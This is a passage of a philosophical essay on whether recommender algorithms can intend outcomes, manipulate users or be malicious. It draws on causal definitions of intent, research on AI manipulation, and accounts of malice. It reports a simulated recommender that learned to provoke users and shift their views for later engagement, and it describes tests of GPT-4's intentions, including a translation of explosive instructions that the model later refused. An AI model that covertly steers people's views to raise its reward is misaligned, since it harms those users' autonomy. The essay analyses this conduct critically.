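- Intent depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him with the car.
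- An agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, but the set must be as small as possible. This leaves out the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.
- An agent may bring about an outcome in some circumstances and merely benefit from luck in others. A spy who signals to enemy submarines intends to send them into a minefield only when his signal makes a difference to where they go.

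In symbols, an agent following policy π intends a set of outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[reward under π] ≤ E[reward under π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set would do. E stands for the average over everything that might happen.

Ward and colleagues apply this to a recommender, adapting an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans. A user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that matches the preference, and always watches addictive content. The system gets a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It can therefore get the maximum reward with a policy of always matching the preference or a policy of always showing addictive content.

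A system that always showed comedy would earn 0.5 on average. If users who prefer drama were certain to watch anyway, the always-comedy system would earn 1, the same as a system that shows addictive content. The system that shows addictive content therefore intends to make drama lovers watch. The same calculation with an always-drama policy shows that it also intends to make comedy lovers watch. If a user falls asleep with the app running, this counts as watching, but the system does not intend it because the user would have "watched" whatever the system chose.

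Under this definition, the policy that matches people's preferences also intends to make them watch, so the definition does not explain what is wrong with addictive content. It identifies which outcomes the system acts to bring about, and people still have to judge those outcomes and how the system achieves them.

### Four versions of the recommender

In that example the system does not change the user. The four invented cases below, which are not from Ward and colleagues, add such a change. A system can show the man harsh or mild clips this month, and it earns one point for each hour he watches this month and next. Only the harsh clips shift his political views.

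| Case | Harsh clips earn | Mild clips earn | Mild clips earn if the outcome is guaranteed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. His views shift, with no effect on reward | 40 + 30 = 70 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 60 | The shift is a side effect |
| 2. His shifted views raise next month's watch time | 20 + 50 = 70 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 + 50 = 80 | The shift is an intended means |
| 3. As in case 2, and the shift distresses him, with no effect on reward | 20 + 50 = 70 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 60 | The distress is unintended |
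| 4. The system also earns 30 points if he is distressed, and harsh clips distress him | 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 | The distress is an intended end |

In case 1, the system shows harsh clips because they hold the man's attention this month. Even if his views were guaranteed to shift whatever it showed, it would have no reason to switch to mild clips.

In case 2, harsh clips lose the system ten hours this month, and only the shift in his views makes up for the loss. If his views were going to shift anyway, mild clips would gain it more hours. The program in the user-tampering simulation acted this way, if we count its training as part of the agent. Provoking users lost it clicks at first but brought in more later.

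In case 3, one system intends the shift but not the distress, even though the distress always follows the shift. The distress is like Alice's car. If distress made the man scroll for longer at night, it would raise the reward and become an intended means. The system could also obliquely intend the distress if it can predict that the distress is almost certain.

In case 4, distress is part of the objective. The definition treats means and ends alike, so telling them apart requires fixing the hours of viewing as well. In case 2, if the man were certain to watch for 20 hours this month and 50 the next whatever the system showed, harsh and mild clips would score the same. In case 4, harsh clips would still score 30 points more. No sensible company would reward distress deliberately, but it could do so by accident. For example, a charity might give its app credit for every distressed user it refers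 to a counsellor, and the app would then gain credit by upsetting people. Whether even that counts as malice depends on what malice requires beyond intent.

Real clips may increase viewing time in two ways at once. Suppose that harsh clips keep a man watching for 40 hours this month and change his views, which brings him back for 50 hours next month, for a total of 90. If the system showed him mild clips instead, guaranteeing only the change in his views would bring the total to 80 hours, and guaranteeing only this month's 40 hours would bring it to 70. Mild clips match the 90 hours only when both are guaranteed, so the system intends both.

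Given the same clips and the same man, a myopic system, which earns points only for this month, also chooses harsh clips, because 40 is more than 30. His views change just as much, and he watches just as much next month. But the change in his views doesn't affect this system's reward, so it is a side effect. Someone who could see only the feed and the man could not tell which of the two systems he was using.

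A causal diagram is sometimes enough to rule out intent. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal route runs from its decision through the outcome to its reward. In Case 1, no such route runs through the man's views, so the system cannot intend to change them. Finding a route does not prove intent, because the route may not be the reason for what the system does. Researchers use the same condition to identify possible instrumental goals. Intent concerns why the agent chose its policy, whereas an incentive concerns what the best policies could gain from controlling something.

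### Manipulation and "as if"

A system can intend to change people without manipulating them, as a maths tutor does. Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation on four axes.

- **Incentive.** Would influencing the person increase the system's reward in training?
- **Intent.** Can we understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective?
- **Covertness.** How far is the person unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them?
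- **Harm.** Is the person worse off than if the system had not acted?

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" proposes that a system manipulates someone if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change that person, intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm, because people disagree about which changes are harmful and because some influence is plausibly both manipulative and beneficial. For instance, making people opt out of organ donation instead of opting in greatly increases the number of donors. The paper also considers the stricter rule that all intentional influence is manipulation, but that rule would classify software as manipulative for ordering maths exercises so that pupils learn more.

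This definition depends heavily on covertness, which is hard to measure. Users of a video app usually know that it tries to keep them watching, but few could say how it chose the last clip, so most are unaware of the specific ways it influences them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of conversational AI, uses a different definition, in which a system covertly steers a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. A feed whose users all know that it maximises watch time fits the second definition less easily, even if they do not know how it does so.

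Carroll and colleagues need the words "as if" because a system can behave manipulatively without ever having had an incentive. They would call a recommender with randomly set parameters manipulative if it covertly influenced users in many settings in ways that raised engagement, even though it was never trained and so has no reward. They would say the same of a lookup table, a fixed list of what to show in each situation, if it covertly influenced every user across varied settings. They would probably not say so if it influenced one person in one setting and otherwise acted at random. They also say a system attempts manipulation when it plans covert influence using a mistaken causal model, even though its users cannot be influenced in that way.

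*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies this account to the "purposefully manipulative techniques" that the Act addresses. Intent in this sense does not require human-like reasoning, and it distinguishes systematic manipulation from manipulation by chance.

### Whether the system would adapt

A lookup table can have a systematic pattern by accident, so other researchers use a different test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions began to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

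One method tests whether a system changes its choices when their consequences change. In an example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. An experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, gives the mouse enough trials to find out, and sees whether it now goes left. In a separate experiment, the experimenter makes the ice reverse most of the mouse's steps. If the mouse's choice changes in both experiments, it depends on how the mouse's moves affect its position and how its position affects its chance of getting cheese. From many such experiments, the method works out which parts of a system make decisions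 and which outcomes those decisions serve.

The test works only if the mouse has time to learn about each change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, without warning, even a clever mouse will still go right, where the cheese used to be. Similarly, if a recommender keeps showing harsh clips on the evening a viewer suddenly tires of them, that does not prove it is indifferent to his reaction.

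On Kenton and colleagues' account, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not one.

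Whether a recommender passes such a test depends on what we count as the system. Suppose harsh clips begin to drive viewers away. A ranking model that has stopped learning will keep scoring them as before, apart from any change in the records it receives about each user. If the platform retrains the model every day, it will soon show fewer harsh clips. The system that adapts is the model plus its training, and perhaps also the engineers who compare versions and keep the one that does better. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their direction from the process that made them. But it also means that a test may find intent in something that includes the company's staff, which is not usually what people mean when they say "the algorithm" intended something.

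The two accounts disagree about a lookup table that arose by chance. Carroll and colleagues would still treat its behaviour as intentional for their purposes, while on the adaptive account it is no more purposeful than a rock. If an optimal planner wrote the table, both accounts allow for something purposeful, since the planner would have written a different table for a different world. How the table came about matters little to a user who wants protection from manipulation, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what the system will do when conditions change.

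### What happened when researchers tested trained systems

Reading a trained system's beliefs is difficult, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. They fix an outcome, let the system adapt, and see whether its policy changes. If it does, and no smaller set of fixed outcomes would have had the same effect, the system behaviourally intended the outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the one based on beliefs if the system is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises its reward under every such change, and if it switches policies only when switching strictly increases its reward.

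They first apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the program's behavior, so getting the coin alone was not its reason for running. A second program had trained with coins in many different places and changed course when researchers moved the coin, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

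Both programs would have collected the coin at the right-hand end, so their scores in ordinary levels could not have distinguished them. Likewise, a rise in watch time does not show whether a recommender found better clips or changed its viewers.

Ward and colleagues then tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised chewing an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical attention, since it changed its advice once that was assured.

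In another test, the model's goal was to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then it stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had. The definition requires this pattern for an intended means.

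In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused to translate the same text when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, as in the case of Louis and the pedestrian. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Teaching him could be unintentional on the first explanation and intentional on the second, and the two replies are not enough to tell which is right.

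These tests of GPT-4 are demonstrations with a few prompts and do not measure how often the model behaves in each way. Ward and colleagues counted a reply as a change of policy if its meaning changed, but language models can respond to small differences in wording that have nothing to do with the outcome. In CoinRun, Ward and colleagues did not check every smaller set of outcomes because there are too many.

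### Applying the tests to a feed

Much of the difficulty comes from the assumption of robust optimality. A system that fails to adapt may not have intended the outcome, or it may be too inaccurate to detect that it no longer needs to act. Recommender systems predict individuals badly and often learn from old records, so the test is inconclusive when a feed keeps showing provocative clips to a man whose views have already shifted. The behavioural test can also find intent where there is none. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it could ascribe intent to any system that changes its policy when conditions change. If a researcher gives a test account the viewing history of somebody with extreme views, the feed will change because the system's predictions for that history are different, whether or not it had been trying to produce such viewers.

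The test also assumes that the researcher and the system model the situation the same way. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may divide up the world differently from people, and may influence some aspect of a person's mental state that we have no word for. A researcher who holds "political views" fixed could then miss what the system's policy depends on.

Researchers can fix the outcome in a video game by putting the coin wherever they like, but they can't guarantee that real viewers' opinions will shift regardless of what they watch. A company could instead train two copies of its recommender on simulated users. In one simulation, opinions would respond to the clips, and in the other they would shift by the same amount whatever the recommender showed. If only the first copy learned to show harsh clips at the expense of immediate watch time, that would be evidence that it did so to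 change opinions. The company would need a realistic model of how people's views respond to what they watch, and the experiments on X, Facebook and YouTube have produced conflicting results on whether they respond measurably at all.

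## What malice adds to intent, and when ascribing it is a category error

Evidence that a recommender shows harsh clips in order to change opinions would support ascribing intent in the thin sense, but not malice. A tutor also intends to change what a pupil believes, and the robber in the earlier example may have nothing against the watchman he knocks out.

Some people think that no experiment could show malice, because calling a recommender system malicious is a category error. Their full argument has four premises and two conclusions:

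1. To be malicious towards someone is to want that person harmed, as an end or out of ill will.
2. Wanting a person harmed requires representing them as someone who can be harmed.
3. An engagement ranker does not represent its users in this way and does not want them harmed.
4. Therefore an engagement ranker is not malicious.
5. An engagement ranker is the wrong kind of thing to have such states.
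6. Therefore calling it malicious is a category error.

The first three premises show at most that "the ranker is malicious" is false. The stronger conclusion also needs premise 5.

### What malice requires

In *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, Hassan (2025) describes the nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's account of malice. Schopenhauer traced moral conduct to three motives: compassion, the desire for another's well-being; egoism, the desire for one's own; and malice, the desire for another's misfortune. An egoist may ruin someone's life for a trivial gain, but the suffering is only a means to that gain. A malicious person aims at the suffering itself and may pursue it even to his own detriment.

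Hassan argues that malicious people are not simply egoists in search of pleasure, even if they enjoy hurting others. The argument comes from the English bishop Joseph Butler, who used it against people who reduced kindness to self-interest. Helping a stranger pleases only someone who already cares how the stranger is doing. Likewise, a person must already want somebody to suffer before the suffering can please him.

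Schopenhauer held that compassionate and malicious people both take an interest in what another person feels, whereas an egoist treats others as mere things. A torturer, for example, has to know that his victim is in pain. This supports premise 2.

Premise 1 covers both ill will and harm pursued as an end, and Baehr's *Epistemic Malevolence* (2010) gives a reason to keep both. The philosopher Robert Adams defines malice as opposition to the good for its own sake. Baehr replies that someone who turns on his enemy's friend only to hurt the enemy can develop a real and deep hostility to the friend. A soldier can similarly come to hate opponents he would have had no quarrel with in peacetime. Baehr therefore understands malevolence as making somebody or something an enemy. It has to involve hostility or contempt, tend to lead to action and reflect what the person fundamentally cares about.

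If Baehr is right, a system that harms people only as a means could still be malicious, but it would have to be hostile to them. None of the tests for intent detects hostility.

Baehr also holds that a malevolent person opposes something that she herself regards as good. Someone taught by her whole community that a harmless custom is wicked may fight it all her life, but she is mistaken, not malevolent. McGinn, in *The Uniformity of Evil*, argues that people do evil because they know what good is, and that animals do harm without evil motives. Schopenhauer also thought that only humans torture for the sake of torturing, though Hassan suggests that cats may be a counterexample. A small child can want another child to cry without much idea of what a good life is, and denying that this could be malice seems too strict. Premise 2 is most plausible if it requires only some grasp that the other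 person can suffer.

### What an engagement ranker represents and wants

The program in the user-tampering simulation described each user with six numbers, which counted recommendations and clicks. X's ranker has far more data and predicts how likely a user is to report a post. A report often means that the post upset somebody, but this prediction is only about whether the user will press a button.

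Other systems may come closer to representing harm. In 2017, an Australian newspaper described internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless" (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*). Facebook claimed it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

A recommender system could contain a number that rises when a user is miserable. If the system used that number only to predict which advertisement the user would click on, it would be treating misery as a predictor, like the time of day, without representing it as bad for the user.

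Premise 3 is a claim about particular systems, and it could be wrong about some of them. Large models learn internal patterns that nobody has labelled, and one of these might track users' suffering quite well. The claim about wanting is less likely to be wrong, because an engagement objective rises with clicks, replies and minutes of viewing, and a user's suffering raises it only by increasing these.

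Critics sometimes make the weaker complaint that the algorithm doesn't care about people. Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that resentment and gratitude are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us. If a man steps over an injured stranger, the stranger can resent his indifference, because the man could have cared. Nobody resents a staircase for not caring who falls down it. The complaint about the algorithm is true, but it is a moral criticism only if the algorithm could have cared.

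### False, or a category error?

The main difficulty for the argument is that premise 3 looks like the wrong sort of evidence for a category error. Defenders of the argument point out that the ranker's objective contains clicks and no term for suffering, but nobody has to inspect the number two to know that calling it blue is a category error. If a ranker's objective is relevant to whether it is malicious, a ranker with a different objective might be malicious, and calling this one malicious is false rather than a category error.

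Ordinary speech also gives weak evidence that calling a feed malicious is not a category error. "The feed isn't malicious, it just predicts clicks" sounds like a sensible correction, while "the number two isn't blue" sounds nearly as odd as "the number two is blue". The evidence is weak because a speaker may say "it isn't malicious, it's software" to reject the whole question.

On one theory, a category mistake is odd because it presupposes something that is not true. "Tom has stopped smoking" presupposes that Tom used to smoke, and "the ranker is malicious" would presuppose that the ranker has attitudes towards people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*, Asher (2011) and Magidor (2013) have defended this approach in detail. Other philosophers hold that category mistakes are false, in which case calling an attribution of malice a category error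 explains why it is false. On either view, anyone who calls the attribution a category error still has to show that the ranker is the wrong kind of thing to be malicious.

That depends on which kind we have in mind. "Software" is too broad, because it is an open question whether a program could ever have a mind. "Engagement ranker" is narrower, but a narrow description can make the point trivial. An accountant's job does not include hating anyone, yet an accountant can hate his clients, because he is more than his job. Premise 5 therefore also needs the claim that the system contains nothing beyond what ranking requires, or at least nothing that could amount to wanting. The support for that claim varies by system.

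### Three systems

Ascribing malice to a fixed scoring rule, such as the formula from the bus-timetable example that scores posts on clicks and replies, is the clearest case of the category error. The formula consists of two multiplications and an addition, and nothing in it could be a desire. Even if an engineer replaced the reply term with the chance that a user will cry, the formula would not want anyone to cry, though a cruel person might be glad to use it.

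People do call such things malicious in a borrowed sense, which is not a category error because it describes the maker's purpose. A malicious letter is one that somebody wrote to hurt someone, and malicious software is something that somebody made to do damage. In this sense the crying formula could be malicious, and the formula with clicks and replies would be malicious only if somebody had chosen it to hurt people.

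The long-horizon program that learned to provoke simulated users has something like a goal, since the clicks it gains later explain why it gives up clicks now. If its designers had rewarded it for making users cry, the same algorithm could have learned to do that. Whether it aims at harm therefore depends on its reward, so the claim that it is trying to hurt people is false, but it is not a category error. The closest human comparison is Schopenhauer's egoist, who pursues his own well-being, although the program has no well-being to pursue.

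This program's six counts of recommendations and clicks cannot amount to hatred of a user, so calling it hostile may well be a category error. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a much larger learner whose internal workings nobody fully understands.

Nothing technical prevents somebody from building a system that is rewarded for distress. *Unethical Research* (2016), a paper about how people might deliberately create malevolent AI, relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The paper adds that people could put a harmful goal into a system during design or after it is finished.

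Suppose the man who scratched his former colleague's car builds a feed for the colleague to use. The feed learns by reinforcement, and its reward comes from a wristband that measures stress. Is the system pursuing a malicious goal of its own, or only carrying out its builder's?

A spiteful letter does its harm once and cannot adjust if the reader laughs, but a recommender built to upset a colleague drops the clips that fail and finds others that work. It would carry on if its builder forgot his grudge or died. By the causal definition of intent, the system itself aims at the colleague's stress. The builder supplied that goal, but this does not settle whether it is also the system's own, since people can acquire their hatreds from their parents.

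Butler's argument answers the objection that the system wants only reward and uses stress as a means to get it. By that reasoning, no system trained by reward could have any other end. It makes more sense to treat reward as the way training sets a goal than as something else the system wants.

A better objection is that the system pursues the wristband's stress reading, which is only a proxy for suffering, just as a click is a proxy for satisfaction. Suppose the colleague lends the wristband to a friend who goes jogging. The reading rises and the system collects its reward as usual, but the builder would be disappointed if he found out, because he wanted his colleague to suffer. An engineer might reduce this gap by combining several measurements of the colleague's life, and at some point it would be a stretch to insist that the system was aiming only at readings.

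Wilby draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker's idea that an act is attributable to someone if it comes from that person's own deep cares and commitments. Wilby suggests that current or near-future AI might deliberate about means and be sensitive to harm without having ends of its own, so its acts would not be attributable to it in this sense. Malice seems to require this kind of attributability. On that view, although the feed pursues harm itself, the malice belongs to the man who built it.

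The system's builders may also lack malice. If the charity's counselling app learned to upset users to earn credit, it would be pursuing their distress even though nobody at the charity wished them ill.

### Whether a machine could want someone harmed

Functionalism defines a mental state by its typical causes, its effects on behaviour and its relations to other states. Fear, for instance, is the state that danger tends to cause and that makes a creature want to get away. On this view, it does not matter what the creature is made of, so a machine with a state that played the same role would be afraid.

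*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies a similar strategy to another supposedly human attribute. Its author, drawing on Dennett, proposes that we decide whether a system has free will by checking for intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. A comparable checklist for malice, built from Schopenhauer's and Baehr's accounts, might ask whether a system

- keeps track of a particular person and of how that person's life is going
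- acts to make that life worse, even at a cost to its other goals
- goes on looking for a way to hurt the person if it learns that a sign of suffering was misleading.

No engagement ranker described so far passes this test, so a functionalist would call "the ranker is malicious" false. But a functionalist would also reject any version of premise 5 that covers all machines, because a machine could pass the test.

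A functionalist account may make it too easy to count something as malicious. A monster in a video game can follow the player, ignore decoys and attack even when doing so damages its own health, yet hardly anyone thinks it hates the player. Functionalists can answer that hatred has a much richer role, which includes memories of what the person did, beliefs about what they deserve and some possibility of a change of heart. This richer role excludes the monster, but it also makes it harder for anything like a feed to count as malicious.

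The opposing reply is that malice requires understanding or feeling, not just playing a role. McGinn claims that evil depends on grasping the good, which requires understanding. Schopenhauer explains malice by the malicious person's own inner suffering, which requires feeling. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) goes further and ties the question to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. It proposes that one could in principle infer whether a system would be malicious or altruistic by working out the full structure that the theory identifies with the system's conscious experience. One reason to examine a system's internal structure is that an advanced system might pretend to be kind.

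Requiring consciousness for malice would make malicious software a category error only if software could not be conscious, and the paper treats conscious AI as a real future possibility. The claim that a fixed formula feels nothing is hardly controversial. The same claim about large learning systems is very plausible, but it rests on disputed theories of mind, not on the meaning of "malicious".

If malice requires a feeling, it more plausibly requires one about the victim, such as enjoyment or hatred, than the ability to share the victim's pain. A man who has never felt sympathy but enjoys hurting people still seems malicious. *'All AIs are psychopaths'?* (2025) argues that comparing debates about the responsibility of psychopaths and of AI agents exposes assumptions that people rarely state about what moral agency requires.

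Wilby describes a route that avoids these theories. On Strawson's view, to be morally responsible is to be a fit participant in a practice in which people blame each other, feel remorse and forgive. A machine that could take part would be responsible, whatever it was made of. This helps explain responsibility, but someone can be malicious without being responsible in this sense. We may call a remorseless killer malicious while doubting that he can take part in the practice.

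### Manipulation without intent

A critic who stops calling the feed malicious may still call it manipulative, since people can manipulate others without ill will. Whether they can do so without intent is disputed, and several philosophers have tried to answer the question. Carroll and colleagues avoided it for AI by asking whether a system behaves "as if" it were pursuing an incentive.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Persuasion offers reasons a person can weigh, and coercion removes their acceptable alternatives. Both are usually open, whereas manipulation works because the target does not notice it. They would not call nutrition labels manipulative, but they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is, though the manipulation may be justified. In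 their view, online manipulation does its deepest harm to autonomy, because people end up acting for reasons they can't recognise.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be covert. In one of his examples, Marianne, a moderate Republican, uses Twitter believing that its algorithm favours emotional posts and knowing that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away more resentful of the left and the media. Klenk thinks that she has been manipulated, although nothing was hidden from her. He adds that if noticing an influence stopped it from being manipulation, whether people had been manipulated would depend on how alert they were, and victims might seem at fault for failing to notice. Susser and his co-authors could reply that the attempt to hide an influence is what matters. Parts of their paper support this, but they also hold that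 manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it.

Klenk proposes that someone acts manipulatively towards a person if he

1. aims to get that person to do, think or feel something by some method
2. disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A company meets both conditions if it wants the man with the fitness videos to keep watching and doesn't care whether its recommendations show him any good reason to. It needs neither ill will nor secrecy. Some parents and well-meaning officials also meet them, which Klenk accepts because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. A ranker fits less clearly. It may have an aim in the thin sense, but it disregards people's reasons only in the sense that it has no capacity to consider them.

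Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson argue in "Manipulative Machines" (2022) that manipulation doesn't require intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) explains their view with an invented case. An engineer at Instagram trains an algorithm to recommend videos that hold people's attention, and it learns to show Americans of all kinds far-right videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, while others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so it seems wrong to call him the manipulator.

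If we simply dropped the requirement of intent, too much would count as manipulation. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly longs to get drunk. The sight of the stranger affects him in a way that bypasses his reason, but the stranger has not manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a behaviour that influences people in this way is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. Daniel's reaction plays no part in explaining the stranger's appearance, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to.

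On this account, the feed may manipulate the man with the fitness videos into watching, since it shows him the clips partly because they keep viewers like him watching. It does not follow that the feed manipulates his politics. If the system is myopic, the change in his views explains none of its recommendations. A long-horizon learner that recommended clips because viewers whose politics have changed watch more would manipulate his views as well.

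The account also applies well beyond machines. Some orchids resemble female wasps because the resemblance attracts males, which pollinate them. If the orchid manipulates the wasp, then calling an algorithm manipulative in this sense would not by itself imply blame.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, doubts that manipulation is the best way to explain the wrong. He notes that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude, and he thinks there are good grounds for this. If Brandon invites Alice to a concert, not knowing that pictures of her friends' nights out have just made her feel inadequate, he does not manipulate her, even if she accepts because of her insecurity. On social media, however, Graff cannot confidently attribute the intention to anyone or anything. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, and public statements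 are poor evidence of them. Individual employees may neither foresee nor intend what the company's products do, and the idea that algorithms have intentions is highly controversial.

Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues are on the right track, but he objects that usually nobody can explain why a complex learning system produced a particular result. Their condition may not require an explanation that specific. If engineers lower the weight on replies and angry posts become rarer, that weight helps explain the angry posts, even if no one knows why a particular post reached a particular user. But outsiders cannot run such tests, and a company that never ran them could claim it didn't know what the weight was doing.

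Another approach starts from the person affected. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and holds that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. Technology can enable injustice, so it can manipulate us whether or not it has intentions. The difficulty is then deciding which influences are unjust.

### Wrong and preventable without malice

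Under Graff's autonomy risk view, online influence that predictably risks undermining people's autonomy is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. The view leaves open whether to call such influence manipulation. Graff compares such influence to negligence. A housing company whose neglected building collapses on its tenants has wronged them, whatever its intentions. Someone who exposes people to asbestos has wronged them even if they never fall ill, or if nobody can prove what caused a particular cancer.

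The asbestos comparison suits radicalisation well. It may be impossible to show that a feed turned a particular person towards extremism, but a company could still have strong evidence that a design increases the number of such cases.

Graff names two conditions for autonomy. A person must be able to act for good reasons, and the reasons he acts on must fit his wider commitments and plans. A false story about immigrants gives the man in the fitness example no real reason to hate them, however convincing it seems. A clip that keeps him scrolling until two in the morning, when he had meant to train at six, may tempt him away from a plan he still endorses. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, so a feed can make someone less autonomous without controlling him.

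The philosophers Nys and Engelen object that people are often irrational without any help from platforms. Graff replies that the wrong lies in adding to the risk, and that algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday encounters do not. His reply is partly empirical. Decades of medical evidence show that asbestos is dangerous, but the evidence about feeds is much thinner. Ranking shifted opinions in the X experiment, but a person who changes his mind has not necessarily lost autonomy. Graff says his examples are mostly illustrative and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work.

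*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates malice from danger for AI in general. It lists poorly specified objectives, unexpected generalisation, harmful human use and unsafe institutional incentives as sources of dangerous behaviour that don't require machine malevolence. Harmful human use may involve human malice, but the other three need not.

Harm without malice can still be someone's fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) distinguishes natural evils, such as hurricanes, which do not result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, from moral evils, which do. A feed's effects differ from a hurricane's because people choose the feed's objective, can measure what it does and can change it.

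Nothing in the study suggests that anyone wanted or expected the bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform to keep people on the app later. Negligence would begin if a company knew the reminders had this effect and still sent them to all of its users every night. It would be harming their sleep without wishing any of them ill, and it could prevent the harm by switching the reminders off.

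## Recommenders and agents built on language models

The claim that a ranker does not represent its users as people who can suffer is easy to defend when the program stores only six numbers for each user, but harder when the ranker is a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. That text includes novels, court reports and advice columns, so a model that predicts it well has learned a good deal about what hurts people and why some people set out to hurt others. If asked how to make a lonely colleague feel worse, it could probably suggest things that would work.

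A language model can also state aims, which the program that learned to provoke simulated users could not do. When a chatbot writes "I want you to suffer", it is hard to tell what the sentence is evidence of. A novelist can write the same line for a villain, and understand it perfectly, without wanting anyone to suffer.

Many feeds now use parts of this technology, but the designs that companies have described mostly leave out both abilities.

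### What the new feeds predict

According to X's documentation, the transformer behind the "For You" feed uses code adapted from Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released openly, to recommend posts. The ranker still only predicts viewers' responses and does not write sentences about them or plans for them.

X's switch to a transformer makes its feed harder to inspect. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says the release is less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, he says, but a transformer now selects posts. Anyone looking for a bias or an aim would have to test how the trained model behaves.

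Other platforms have changed how they describe items. A conventional recommender gives each video an arbitrary number and learns about it from who watched it. A semantic ID replaces that number with a short string of codes computed from the video's content. Similar videos share codes, so the system can relate a new video to similar ones before anyone has watched it. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, lists Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou among the companies that feed such codes into their ranking models.

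YouTube's ranking model reads the codes of the candidate video, the video now playing and the user's watch history. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports that this raised "satisfied engagement" by 0.80% on the page where people watch videos. *Beyond Item IDs* (2026) reports 6.81% more "satisfied views" of recent uploads on a large short-video platform. Both figures measure viewers' responses, whatever the word "satisfied" adds.

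Generative recommenders produce the semantic ID of the next item, much as a chatbot produces the next word, instead of scoring a few hundred candidates. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a single model that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers that followed them at the streaming service Yandex Music. Predicting the next item missed distinctions that the existing ranking objectives captured, so the engineers also trained the model to imitate the scores of a larger ranker. The number of active users rose by 1.41%.

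*TGR* (2026) describes three designs from another company's production system, all running on live traffic. One uses the language-model architecture but still gives each item a score, one generates the whole list, and one adds reasoning to the generation.

A model that only predicts the next item a user will choose is myopic, though A/B tests on measures such as active users may still act as an outer optimization loop. Reading text or codes can improve the model's predictions but does not make it an agent with plans.

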